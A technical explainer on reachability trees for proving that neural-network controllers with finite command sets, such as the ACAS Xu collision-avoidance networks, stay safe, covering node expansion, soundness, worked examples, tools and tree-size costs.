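# Reachability trees for verifying neural-network controllers

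## Neural-network controllers with a finite set of commands

A reachability tree is a data structure for proving that a machine controlled by a neural network stays safe. It suits controllers that choose one command at regular intervals from a short fixed list, such as turn left, turn right or carry on. An analysis program starts from a set of possible initial states and follows every command the controller might issue. The resulting sets of states form the tree. If none of them contains an unsafe state, the machine will stay safe for the period the tree covers, whichever of those initial states it starts in.

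The technique belongs to formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such proof from falsification, the search for an input that makes the system fail. Falsification is good at finding faults, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the system has none. Simulation has the same limit because it tests only some of the infinitely many possible starting states.

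### The closed loop

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) combines a plant, the physical system under control, with a controller that runs once every $T$ seconds. Differential equations describe the plant's motion, and each period of $T$ seconds is one control step. At time $jT$, a sampler reads the plant's state $s_j$. A pre-processing stage turns the state into the network's inputs, for instance by converting coordinates into a distance and an angle. The network then computes one score for each command, and a post-processing stage picks the command with the best score. The actuators hold that command constant for a full period (a zero-order hold).

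The plant obeys $s'(t) = f(t, s(t), u(t))$, where the command $u(t)$ comes from a finite set $U = \{u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(P)}\}$. The command that the controller computes from $s_j$ takes effect only at $(j+1)T$, because a real computer needs part of the period to run the network. Some other models omit this delay. The state of the loop is the pair $(s, u)$, the plant's state and the command in force, because the controller's next command may depend on its last one. The plant and controller are deterministic in this model, so each starting pair leads to exactly one trajectory.

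A controller can have a finite command set because its designer lists the permitted manoeuvres or because its outputs are rounded. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) deals with the second case, in which a learned controller's quantised outputs form a finite "action alphabet".

### ACAS Xu

The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it gives its own aircraft (the ownship) advice about another aircraft (the intruder). The five advisories are clear of conflict (no turn), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

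The original design stores the scores in a lookup table that its developers computed offline by dynamic programming. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives the table's size as 120 million grid points with five scores each, or over 2 GB even after heavy thinning. Certified avionics could not hold that much. Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB network to approximate the table, but it took fifty times as long to produce an advisory. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs at each control step, and the array is slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final array had a near mid-air collision probability of $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$, against $1.472 \times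 10^{-4}$ for the table. But Julian and colleagues wrote that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and they looked to formal methods for that guarantee.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for proving properties of neural networks and used an array of 45 such networks as its case study. The public version has served as a benchmark ever since. Each public network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The lowest score marks the best advisory in the public networks, as *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, whereas the highest score does in the 2018 paper.

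These networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*), so a proof or counterexample about them applies to the benchmark and not to the tables in operation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of points where the tables give clear of conflict, but on only 57 to 70 per cent where they call for a turn. Poor training may not be the whole reason, because the networks and the tables probably come from different versions of the system. Each of the five tables has nearly 90 million states, far more than a fifth of the number in the 2018 table.

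Clavière and colleagues reduced the problem to a form that a reachability analysis can handle. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, which leaves five networks in play. The intruder first appears 8,000 ft away and keeps a straight course at 600 ft/s, while the ownship flies at 700 ft/s and obeys the advisories. A collision is any separation below 500 ft. The intruder should have left sensor range again within 20 seconds, or 20 control steps. In the ownship's own frame, with the intruder at $(x, y)$, the $y$-axis pointing ahead, $\psi$ the intruder's relative heading and $u$ the turn rate in radians per second, the equations of motion are

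$$x' = -v_{int}\sin\psi + u\,y, \qquad y' = v_{int}\cos\psi - v_{own} - u\,x, \qquad \psi' = -u.$$

### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Most early work on the benchmark verified single evaluations of a network. A typical property requires that the network command a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This is an open-loop property because it relates one input to one output without modeling the aircraft. It does not establish whether the turn is fast enough or whether the controller will cancel it three seconds later.

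In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, a slow ownship flying at 140 ft/s meets an intruder flying at 1,113 ft/s. The controller orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within its operating range of 60,760 ft, and it orders right turns at every step for the next 56 seconds. The aircraft still end up 309 ft apart. Any property of the form "the controller turns when an intruder approaches" holds throughout this trajectory, even though it ends in a collision. The simulated conditions were also favourable, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that never manoeuvred.

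Very accurate networks can fail in the same way. *BehaVerify* (2026), a study of a verification tool for behaviour trees, describes a drone whose network had an accuracy of 0.9995. In closed loop, the network could keep issuing the same unproductive action, so that the drone stopped and never reached its target. This failure involved no crash, but its cause is general. The network's output changes the plant's state, the new state becomes the next input, and a rare error can lead straight back to the input that produced it.

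### Reachable sets and soundness

Verifying the closed loop requires a statement about all trajectories at once. Let $I$ be the set of allowed starting states and $E$ the set of unsafe ones. The reachable set $R_t$ contains every state the loop can be in at time $t$ after starting in $I$, and $R_{[0,\tau]}$ is the union of these sets from time 0 to the horizon $\tau$. The system is safe up to the horizon if $R_{[0,\tau]} \cap E = \emptyset$, that is, if no state it can reach in that time is unsafe.

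No algorithm can compute $R_{[0,\tau]}$ exactly for non-linear plants in general. Verification tools compute an over-approximation instead, a set $\widetilde{R}_{[0,\tau]}$ that contains the true reachable set and may contain unreachable states as well. The test becomes

$$\widetilde{R}_{[0,\tau]} \cap E = \emptyset.$$

If $\widetilde{R}_{[0,\tau]}$ does not intersect $E$, neither does the smaller reachable set inside it. A method built this way is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe. If $\widetilde{R}_{[0,\tau]}$ does intersect $E$, the system may be unsafe, or the intersection may contain only states that the system cannot reach, so the result is "not proved". In practice, soundness also depends on the implementation, and Bak and Tran warn that floating-point errors can make some network verifiers unsound.

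The simplest shape for such a set is a box, with one interval for each state variable. In an ACAS Xu example from Clavière and colleagues, $x$ is between −20 and 0 ft, $y$ is between 8,000 and 8,500 ft, $\psi$ is between 3.10 and 3.14 radians, and the two speeds are fixed. Paired with the command "no turn", this box represents infinitely many encounters in which the intruder is ahead and coming almost straight at the ownship.

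Propagating a box of states through one control step takes two computations. One encloses the plant's motion under a known command, and the other determines which commands the network might issue next.

### Enclosing the plant's motion

Validated simulation follows a box of starting points and keeps a guaranteed bound on the error, whereas ordinary numerical integration follows one starting point without such a bound. Given the differential equation, a constant command and a box at time $t_1$, it returns a large box that contains every solution from $t_1$ to $t_2$ and a tighter box that contains every solution at $t_2$. The usual algorithm first finds the large box with a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that no solution leaves it during the interval. To get the tighter box, it then applies a standard integration formula such as Runge–Kutta and adds a bound on the truncation error, which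 is the formula's own error.

In the head-on box above, the aircraft close at about 1,300 ft/s, so $y$ lies between about 6,700 and 7,200 ft after one second, and between about 6,700 and 8,500 ft over the whole second. The next control step starts from the smaller box, but the safety check uses the larger one. At this speed the intruder can cross the full 1,000 ft width of the collision circle in under 0.8 seconds, so a check only at whole seconds could miss a collision. Bak and Tran nevertheless check only once a second to simplify the problem, and mention enlarging the initial set as a way to cover the times between.

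A single box covering a whole second can include many states that no trajectory reaches, because the trajectories curve. Clavière and colleagues therefore split each control step into ten shorter integrations and keep ten small boxes instead of one large one.

### Bounding the network's scores

The networks here are feedforward networks with ReLU units. Each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The output layer forms weighted sums without the cut at zero. Clavière and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

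$$h_1 = \max(0,\; -x_1 + 4x_2 + 5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 3x_1 - 8x_2 + 6), \qquad y = -0.5\,h_1 + h_2 + 2.$$

For the input (1, 2) the sums are 12 and −7, so $h_1 = 12$, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = -4$.

Now let the input be any point of the box $0 \le x_1 \le 2$, $0 \le x_2 \le 1$. Interval arithmetic finds the smallest value of a weighted sum by taking the low end of each variable with a positive weight and the high end of each variable with a negative one. For the largest value it does the opposite. The first sum then lies in [3, 9] and the second in [−2, 12]. The ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to [0, 12]. One pass through the network therefore shows that, for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box, the output lies between $-4.5 + 0 + 2 = -2.5$ and $-1.5 + 12 + 2 = 12.5$.

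Interval arithmetic can fail to determine which command a network chooses. Suppose $y$ is the score of command A, add a second output $0.5\,h_1 + h_2 + 2$ as the score of command B, and let the controller issue the command with the lower score. B's score exceeds A's by exactly $h_1$, which is at least 3 everywhere in the box, so the controller always issues A. Interval arithmetic puts B's score in [3.5, 18.5], which overlaps A's interval, so the analysis cannot rule B out. This interval is wider than necessary, since a score of 18.5 needs $h_1 = 9$ and $h_2 = 12$ together, and these values occur at opposite corners of the box. But the exact range of B's score, [6, 15.5], also overlaps A's interval. Tighter bounds would not be enough, because the two scores rise and fall together and separate ranges lose that information.

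Current verifiers preserve more of the dependence on the inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes bounds that remain linear functions of the inputs throughout the network. For the second neuron, whose sum $z$ can have either sign, such a method can replace the ReLU with two lines that enclose it, 0 from below and $\tfrac{6}{7}(z + 2)$ from above. The first neuron's sum is positive throughout the box, so its ReLU needs no replacement. The verifier can then bound the difference between the two scores directly. The $h_2$ terms cancel, leaving a lower bound of 3, which rules out command B.

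### Continuous commands

Many neural-network controllers output the command itself, such as a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. Reachability analysis for these controllers is simpler in outline. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the common scheme. At each control step, the tool bounds the network's output over the current set of states, which gives a range of commands, and then encloses the plant's motion under every command in that range. This enclosure, called a flowpipe, is a single set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates the same two computations for commands that stay constant over each control interval.

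Uncertainty about the command widens this set without splitting it into cases, but error accumulates because the surplus states of one step become starting states of the next. Wang and colleagues report that this error was severe in early tools that combined plain interval bounds on the network with a separate analysis of the plant. Their tool uses Taylor models, each a polynomial plus a small error interval, to track how the current state depends on the initial one.

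Covering all possible commands with a single range works poorly when the command set is finite. Suppose that, from some box of states ahead of an intruder, the ownship may turn strongly left or strongly right. A range that covers both turns runs from −3 to 3 degrees per second, so it includes flying straight, which the controller never orders there and which is possibly the only choice that ends in a collision. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory also determines which network runs next, so an analysis that merges the advisories cannot determine which network to bound. Keeping a separate set of states for each possible command avoids both problems, but one box can then have as many as five successors after a single second.

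## How a reachability tree is built

A reachability tree records which sets of plant states can occur with which commands after each control step. The analysis builds the tree by expanding nodes into their children until no branch needs further expansion. Clavière and colleagues define this expansion for controllers that need part of a control step to compute each command.

### Nodes, edges, roots and leaves

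A node is a pair $([s], u)$, where $[s]$ is a box of plant states and $u$ is one command. It represents every state of the loop in which the plant's state lies in $[s]$ and the command in force is $u$. Clavière and colleagues call this pair a symbolic state. A node at depth $j$ describes the loop at time $jT$, when the controller samples the plant.

The root is a node at depth 0 that pairs an initial cell with the command in force at the start. In ACAS Xu, that command is "clear of conflict", because the intruder has only just come into range. The intruder can first appear anywhere on a circle around the ownship, and a single box containing the whole circle would also contain its centre, where the two aircraft have already collided. The analysis therefore starts from many small cells and grows a separate tree from each.

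An edge leads from a node to a child, a node that the loop may occupy one control step later. A leaf is a node without children. Every other node has at least one child and at most $P$, the number of commands. A node's branching factor is its number of children. Every path down from the root gives one sequence of commands. The children of a node all carry different commands, so each trajectory that starts in the root follows exactly one path, but some paths may contain no trajectory.

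### One expansion step

Suppose the analysis has reached a node $([s_j], u_j)$ at depth $j$. It expands the node as follows.

1. It encloses the plant's motion from $jT$ to $(j+1)T$ under the command $u_j$. The enclosure goes to the safety check.
2. It encloses the plant's state at the end of the step in a tighter box $[s_{j+1}]$.
3. It selects the network that goes with $u_j$, converts the sampled box $[s_j]$ into a box of network inputs, and computes an interval for the score of each command.
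4. It lists every command that could have the best score.
5. It creates one child $([s_{j+1}], u')$ for each command $u'$ on the list.

Clavière and colleagues used the existing tools DynIBEX for the plant's motion and ReluVal to bound the network. They used plain interval arithmetic for the pre-processing and post-processing, which are simple functions.

The rule for the list follows from the way the controller chooses. In the public ACAS Xu networks the lowest score wins, so the analysis can remove a command only if its lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of some other command. If the score of command $u^{(i)}$ lies in $[l_i, h_i]$, the list is

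$$\{\,u^{(i)} : l_i \le \min_k h_k\,\}.$$

Take the head-on encounter again, with the intruder 8,000 to 8,500 ft ahead. One second later $y$ lies between about 6,700 and 7,200 ft, and the box for $x$ has widened from [−20, 0] to about [−45, −1], because the intruder's heading is uncertain. Meanwhile the analysis bounds the network that serves a previous advisory of clear of conflict, over the box as it stood at the start of the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it obtains these intervals:

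| Command | Interval for the score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | [1.0, 1.4] | no |
| Weak left | [0.7, 1.1] | yes |
| Weak right | [0.9, 1.3] | no |
| Strong left | [0.5, 0.8] | yes |
| Strong right | [0.6, 1.2] | yes |

The smallest upper end is 0.8, for strong left. Clear of conflict and weak right cannot score that low, so the rule excludes them and the node gets three children. Because the rule compares separate intervals, any of the three may still be a spurious branch, one for a command that the controller never issues from this box.

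### The delay between computing and applying a command

A new command takes effect only at $(j+1)T$, so both halves of an expansion start from the same box $[s_j]$. Each child pairs a box from the end of the step with a command computed from the box at the start.

All children of a node therefore have the same box and differ only in their commands, so one enclosure of the motion is enough for all of them. In the head-on example, the positions of the three children diverge only during the following second. A child with a different command can start from the end box because the plant's state is continuous. The turn rate may jump at $(j+1)T$, but the aircraft's position and heading do not.

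A model without the delay would apply each command immediately and pair it with the box from which the controller computed it. The children would then have different boxes, and the analysis would have to enclose the motion once for each child. If the real controller has a delay, an analysis that ignores it follows the wrong trajectories, because the modeled aircraft starts each turn up to a second early.

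### Where a branch ends

A branch ends when it reaches the horizon, which is $q$ control steps if $\tau = qT$. Clavière and colleagues also end a branch earlier if a node lies entirely inside a target set, the set of states in which the system has finished its task. For ACAS Xu, the target set contains every state with the intruder more than 8,000 ft away.

The analysis can stop at a node only if the node's whole box lies inside the target set. Almost all of the head-on box lies beyond 8,000 ft, but the point directly ahead at exactly 8,000 ft does not, so the analysis has to expand that node. It then also follows some states from which the system would have stopped, which adds unnecessary states to the tree but does not invalidate the proof.

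The analysis tests for the target set only at whole control steps, so it can miss the moment when a trajectory enters it. Clavière and colleagues consider this acceptable if the plant tends to stay in the target set once it enters. An intruder that has left sensor range usually keeps going, but the test would miss one that crossed the boundary and came back within a second, and the analysis would continue to follow it.

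The algorithm reports success only if no enclosure touches the unsafe set and every branch has ended in the target set by the horizon. Success proves that the system is safe until it finishes its task, but the proof does not cover a second encounter with the same intruder after the intruder has left range. When run from many initial cells with a limit on the number of nodes at each depth, the algorithm proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states.

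### Why the procedure is sound

The soundness proof shows by induction over control steps that the nodes at depth $j$ contain every pair of plant state and command that the loop can reach at time $jT$, except on trajectories that have already finished.

At depth 0 this is true because the roots cover all the starting states. Suppose it is true at depth $j$, and take any pair $(s^*, u^*)$ that the loop can reach at $(j+1)T$ without having finished. The trajectory passed through some pair $(s, u)$ at $jT$, and by assumption a node at depth $j$ contains that pair. Since the trajectory had not yet entered the target set, this node does not lie entirely inside the set, so the analysis has expanded it. Validated simulation guarantees that the end box contains $s^*$, and the bounds on the network guarantee that $u^*$ is on the list of commands. One of the children therefore contains $(s^*, u^*)$,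 so the claim holds at depth $j+1$.

The command does not change between samples, so a trajectory inside a node at $jT$ stays inside that node's enclosure of the motion until $(j+1)T$. The union of all these enclosures is the over-approximation $\widetilde{R}_{[0,\tau]}$ that the safety test uses.

The argument requires only that the two tools' enclosures leave nothing out. A looser tool gives larger boxes and more children, but the tree is equally valid. For the same reason, the analysis can replace a node's box with any larger box that contains it, which is the basis for joining nodes.

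*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that it is undecidable whether a neural-network control system ever reaches a given set of states, so no algorithm can settle the question in every case. This holds even for trivial plants and for networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. A reachability tree addresses the narrower question of whether the system can reach those states within a fixed number of steps.

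### A worked example

A one-dimensional plant is simple enough to work through by hand. Each control step lasts one time unit and changes the position $x$ by $u$, which is either −1 or +1. The controller chooses +1 if the sampled $x$ is negative and −1 otherwise, and its choice takes effect one step later. The tree's root is the box [−0.2, 0.2] with $u = -1$ as the current command.

During the first step the plant moves left by one unit. It stays within [−1.2, 0.2] and ends in [−1.2, −0.8]. The sampled box [−0.2, 0.2] contains both negative and non-negative positions, so the controller may select either command. The root therefore has two children, both with the box [−1.2, −0.8], one with command +1 and the other with −1.

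Both children have entirely negative boxes, so the controller selects +1 from either of them. The child with +1 in force moves right, back to [−0.2, 0.2]. The child with −1 in force moves left once more, to [−2.2, −1.8], because the correction takes effect one step late. The next table continues the tree to depth 5 and compares it with the pairs that the loop can actually reach.

| Depth | Nodes in the tree | Number | Pairs that the loop can reach |
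|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.2, 0.2] with −1 | 1 | [−0.2, 0.2] with −1 |
| 1 | [−1.2, −0.8] with +1; [−1.2, −0.8] with −1 | 2 | [−1.2, −1) with +1; [−1, −0.8] with −1 |
| 2 | [−0.2, 0.2] with +1; [−2.2, −1.8] with +1 | 2 | [−0.2, 0) with +1; [−2, −1.8] with +1 |
| 3 | [0.8, 1.2] with +1; [0.8, 1.2] with −1; [−1.2, −0.8] with +1 | 3 | [0.8, 1) with +1; [−1, −0.8] with +1 |
| 4 | [1.8, 2.2] with −1; [−0.2, 0.2] with −1; [−0.2, 0.2] with +1 | 3 | [1.8, 2) with −1; [0, 0.2] with +1 |
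| 5 | [0.8, 1.2] with −1, twice; [0.8, 1.2] with +1; [−1.2, −0.8] with +1; [−1.2, −0.8] with −1 | 5 | [0.8, 1) with −1; [1, 1.2] with −1 |

The discrepancy begins at depth 1. Only trajectories that started left of zero receive the command +1, and they are then in the left half of the box, between −1.2 and −1. Those that started at or right of zero keep the command −1 and are in the right half. But each child carries the whole box, because the expansion loses the link between state and command when it computes the end box and the list of commands separately and then combines them.

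As a result, later boxes are too wide. Suppose any position at or below −2.1 is unsafe. The real loop never goes below −2, but the node [−2.2, −1.8] at depth 2 includes unsafe positions, so the analysis cannot prove safety. The extra positions come from the left half of the parent's box, where the command −1 never applies.

The lost link also creates spurious branches. At time 2, every trajectory that has come back towards zero with the command +1 is still slightly left of zero, so the controller selects +1 again. But the node's box extends to 0.2, so the analysis must also allow for −1. The resulting child at depth 3, [0.8, 1.2] with −1, contains no state that the loop can reach at that time. Two of the five nodes at depth 5 descend from it, and a third is spurious for the same reason. Without this error, the tree would have two nodes at every depth from 1 onwards.

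The analysis determined the possible commands exactly for every box in the example, and the plant's motion was exact too, so none of this is due to loose bounds on the controller. Better network bounds cannot restore a link that the node's format cannot record. Cutting the starting box at zero would fix this example, because all trajectories from the same half would then receive the same commands. The cut is harder to place for a neural network, because the states from which the network selects a given command generally form a region that is neither a box nor known in advance.

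### Structures that resemble a reachability tree

Network verifiers often build a different kind of tree, a case-split tree. To compute exact bounds on a network's output, a verifier can split the input set in two wherever a neuron's weighted sum may be positive or negative, then analyze each part separately. Each edge represents an assumption about one neuron rather than a time step. The verifier may build a case-split tree during a single expansion of a reachability tree and discard it once it has determined which commands are possible.

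A decision tree can also be a controller. It tests the current state, for instance whether $x$ is negative, follows the matching branch, and finds the command at a leaf. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts trained networks into such controllers. A tree of this kind is part of the system under analysis, and its size does not depend on the horizon. The controller in the worked example is a decision tree with one test and two leaves, while the example's reachability tree has 16 nodes by depth 5. One paper on ACAS Xu, discussed below, instead uses "decision tree" to mean the tree of reachable sets.

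The closest structure to a reachability tree is the flowpipe, the single tube of reachable states that tools compute for continuous commands. The master's thesis *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) describes an earlier method that merges all possible network outputs into one convex set and applies that set to the plant. In the worked example, such a tube soon becomes wider than the tree. If the tube admits every command between −1 and +1 whenever the controller might select either, its box is [−2.2, 0.2] at time 2, [−2.2, 2.2] at time 4 and [−3.2, 3.2] at time 5. No box in the tree goes beyond ±2.2 through time 5, and the real loop stays between −2 and 2.

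Jiang's own algorithm branches instead. In one of its test cases, a thermostat's network switches a heater on or off, and the last layer rounds the network's output to the nearest permitted value. At each control step, the algorithm starts a separate tube for each command the network may issue and stores every tube's current set, equation of motion and starting set. It can follow slightly more commands than the procedure of Clavière and colleagues. If the network may output the lowest and highest of three ordered values, the algorithm also follows the middle one, even when the analysis of the network has not found it possible. Plots of branching and non-branching analyses can both look like a bundle of tubes, but only the branching analysis records which command belongs to which set.

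### Building trees with Verse and nnenum

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced Verse, a Python library for verifying scenarios with several interacting vehicles. The user writes each vehicle's decision rules in ordinary Python and supplies a simulator for its motion. Verse then builds what they call an execution tree, in which each node pairs a set of states with a mode. A mode plays the role of a command here, such as "keep to this track" or "move up".

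In one example, two drones meet on the same track and each may switch to another. Verse follows all four combinations, finds that one violates the safety requirement, and proves the other three safe. The tree thus shows which sequence of decisions leads to the violation.

Verse expands nodes from a queue, level by level. For each possible new mode, it checks whether any state in the node satisfies the condition for entering that mode, applies the change, and then encloses the motion in the new mode for one time step. The change comes before the motion, so this model has no one-step delay. Li, Zhu and colleagues state in a proposition that if the change and the motion are both computed exactly, the sets at each depth together equal the reachable set at that time. If they are over-approximated, the sets together contain the reachable set.

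The exact mode-change operation passes on only the states that satisfy the condition. For the rule in the worked example, it would pair the negative half of the box with the command +1 and the other half with −1, preserving the link between state and command. This is possible because the programmer has written the condition as a formula, but a neural network has no such formula written out.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same library, proves that the mathematical model behind the tree has exactly the same behaviours as the scenario the user wrote. It also explains that the approach can handle many vehicles because the tree contains only the combinations of modes that the analysis reaches, even though the number of possible combinations grows multiplicatively with the number of vehicles. The library checks the safety requirements at each combination it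 reaches. A scenario with 7 vehicles and 37 modes took 90 seconds on a laptop.

Verse did not originally handle neural-network controllers. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues added this ability in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* by combining Verse with nnenum, a verifier for ReLU networks. Nnenum starts with fast, approximate bounds. If they do not settle the question, it splits the input set neuron by neuron until it has an answer or no approximated neuron remains. In the latter case, the analysis of the network is exact.

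The combined tool keeps a queue of states and commands for both aircraft. It takes an entry from the queue, uses Verse to compute the reachable set for one second of flight, and checks that set for safety. The nnenum verifier then determines which advisories the ACAS Xu network can issue. Puthumanaillam and colleagues call these "verified" decisions, meaning that the network may issue them, not that they are safe. The tool adds a new entry to the queue for each combination of the two aircraft's commands, with the time advanced by one step. The intruder never manoeuvres in their tests, so one entry has at most five successors, but it could have 25 if both aircraft were equipped.

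Exact analysis of the network removes the spurious branches that loose score intervals would admit, but not those caused by the lost link between states and commands, because the paper's equations apply every verified command to the whole current set. The method also omits the one-step delay, so each command acts on the state from which the network computed it.

Verse's guarantee is also weaker than that of Clavière and colleagues because its default engine for the plant's motion, DryVR, treats the simulator as a black box. DryVR estimates from sample runs how far trajectories that start close together can drift apart. The estimate is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability it holds for all but a small share of cases. A tree built on it can therefore miss a reachable state, so it is not strictly sound. Verse also accepts other engines, including ones that work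 from the differential equations.

Sensor noise raises a similar problem when it is modelled as Gaussian, because no finite box contains every value of a Gaussian variable. Puthumanaillam and colleagues model the error in the intruder's measured position this way, with an arbitrarily chosen mean and variance. Li, Zhu and colleagues instead limited the error to half a metre in either direction in their 2023 experiments with Verse. Verse could then cover every possible sensor reading by enlarging the other vehicles' boxes by that amount before checking which mode changes were possible.

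Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested two encounters. In both, the ownship starts anywhere on a line 2,000 ft long and the intruder starts at one fixed point roughly 50,000 ft away. In the first encounter, the ownship flies at 148 ft/s and the intruder at 579 ft/s. None of the computed tubes crosses the intruder's path in 96 seconds, and the researchers declare the advisories safe for this scenario. In the second, the speeds are 690 and 1,147 ft/s, and about half of the tubes cross the intruder's path within 100 seconds. These crossings may be real conflicts or products of over-approximation, and the researchers did not search for an actual collision to find out which. The trees cover about five times as many control steps as the 20 covered by Clavière and colleagues, but from a far smaller set of starting states. The paper does not report the trees' sizes or how long they took to build.

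## Why the size of the tree determines the cost

At every node, the analysis encloses the plant's motion for one control step and bounds the scores of one network. This takes roughly the same work at each node, so the running time depends mainly on the number of nodes. Clavière and colleagues note that this number can grow exponentially with the number of control steps, because each node may have as many children as there are commands.

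### Counting the nodes

Suppose that every node has $b$ children. The tree then has one node at depth 0, $b$ nodes at depth 1, $b^2$ at depth 2, and so on. Over $q$ control steps the total is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^q = \frac{b^{q+1}-1}{b-1}.$$

The fraction comes from multiplying the sum by $b$ and subtracting the original sum, which leaves $b^{q+1} - 1$. Without branching ($b = 1$), the tree is a single path of $q+1$ nodes.

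Each of the $N_0$ initial cells has its own tree. If one plant simulation takes time $c_{\text{plant}}$ and one network analysis takes $c_{\text{net}}$, the total time is about

$$C \approx N_0 \cdot \frac{b^{q+1}-1}{b-1} \cdot (c_{\text{plant}} + c_{\text{net}}).$$

This estimate is too high by a factor of about $b$, because nodes at the horizon need no expansion, but the error is small compared with the tree's growth. The table applies the formula to 20 control steps and 198,764 initial cells, the number that Clavière and colleagues used for ACAS Xu. The times are based on an invented figure of one millisecond per node.

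| Children per node | Nodes in one tree | Nodes in all trees | Time at 1 ms per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4.2 million | 70 minutes |
| 1.2 | about 225 | 45 million | 12 hours |
| 2 | about 2.1 million | $4.2 \times 10^{11}$ | 13 years |
| 5 | about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 750 million years |

Faster hardware helps little once the tree branches often. If each node has two children, a computer ten times as fast can extend the horizon by about three steps in the same time.

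The two steps at each node rarely require equal amounts of computation. According to *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), the network analysis usually takes up most of it. The paper's algorithm therefore limits calls to the network verifier separately from the number of pieces it divides a state set into, so it can divide the set further without analysing the network again.

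### Why an average branching factor is misleading

Real trees branch unevenly. A node branches when its box lies on or near a decision boundary, a surface where two commands tie for the best score. Otherwise it has one child.

The size of the tree depends on when it branches as well as how often. If every node in a 20-step tree has five children during the first two steps and one child after that, the tree has 25 leaves and 481 nodes. If the branching happens in the last two steps instead, the tree still has 25 leaves but only 49 nodes. In the first tree, the expanded nodes have 1.05 children on average, for which the formula gives about 37 nodes. The formula shows how quickly the amount of computation can grow, but it does not predict the amount for a particular run.

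In the ACAS Xu analysis by Clavière and colleagues, running time varied widely with the intruder's starting position. For each 500 ft of the circle on which the intruder first appears, the analysis took about 50,000 seconds where the intruder came from ahead on the left or right, and about 1,000 seconds or less elsewhere. Branching explains only part of this difference. The algorithm kept at most five nodes at each depth, so a tree over 20 steps needed between 20 and 96 expansions, a factor of less than five. But when a proof failed, the algorithm split the initial cell into eight smaller cells and tried again on each. It could split each of those into eight again, so one difficult cell could require 73 trees.

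### True and spurious branches

A box that straddles a decision boundary contains states from which the controller issues different commands, so the tree branches there. Even an exact analysis of the network produces these branches, and only a smaller box can avoid them. Loose bounds add spurious branches in a band on either side of the boundary.

The width of this band follows from a simple model. Let $g$ be the score of command B minus the score of command A, with the lowest score winning, so that the controller issues A where $g$ is positive. Suppose that $g$ rises by $m$ for every foot of distance from the boundary. A box on A's side extends $r$ feet in each direction from its centre, which is $\delta$ feet from the boundary. The smallest value of $g$ in the box is $m(\delta - r)$, so the box contains states with both commands if $\delta < r$. If the computed lower bound on $g$ is too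 low by $\varepsilon$, the analysis admits both commands whenever

$$\delta \le r + \frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

With $r = 40$ ft, $m = 0.001$ per foot and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (again invented numbers), the box branches anywhere within 140 ft of the boundary instead of within 40 ft. The band is widest where the two scores stay close over a large region, because $m$ is small there. Tighter network bounds and splitting, discussed below, reduce $\varepsilon$. Even with $\varepsilon = 0$, a box may branch unnecessarily because it has become wider than the true set of states, as in the one-dimensional example.

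### Boxes that widen from step to step

Some of the widening comes from real uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the intruder's heading in the head-on encounter, and some comes only from the shape of the sets.

During a strong turn, the intruder's position rotates around the ownship by 3 degrees per second. If the intruder's heading and speed are known exactly, a square set of positions rotates and shifts without changing size. However, the smallest upright box around a square that has turned by an angle $\theta$ is $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ times as wide as the square, or 1.051 times for 3 degrees. The next step starts from this larger box, so the error compounds, which is known as the wrapping effect. After 20 seconds of turning, the box is 2.7 times as wide as the original square. The true set has turned by 60 degrees, and a single box around it would be only 1.37 times as wide as the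 original.

A wider box causes more branching because it reaches more decision boundaries and usually makes the network bounds looser, since more neurons can take either sign. Each additional child then starts the next step with the same oversized box.

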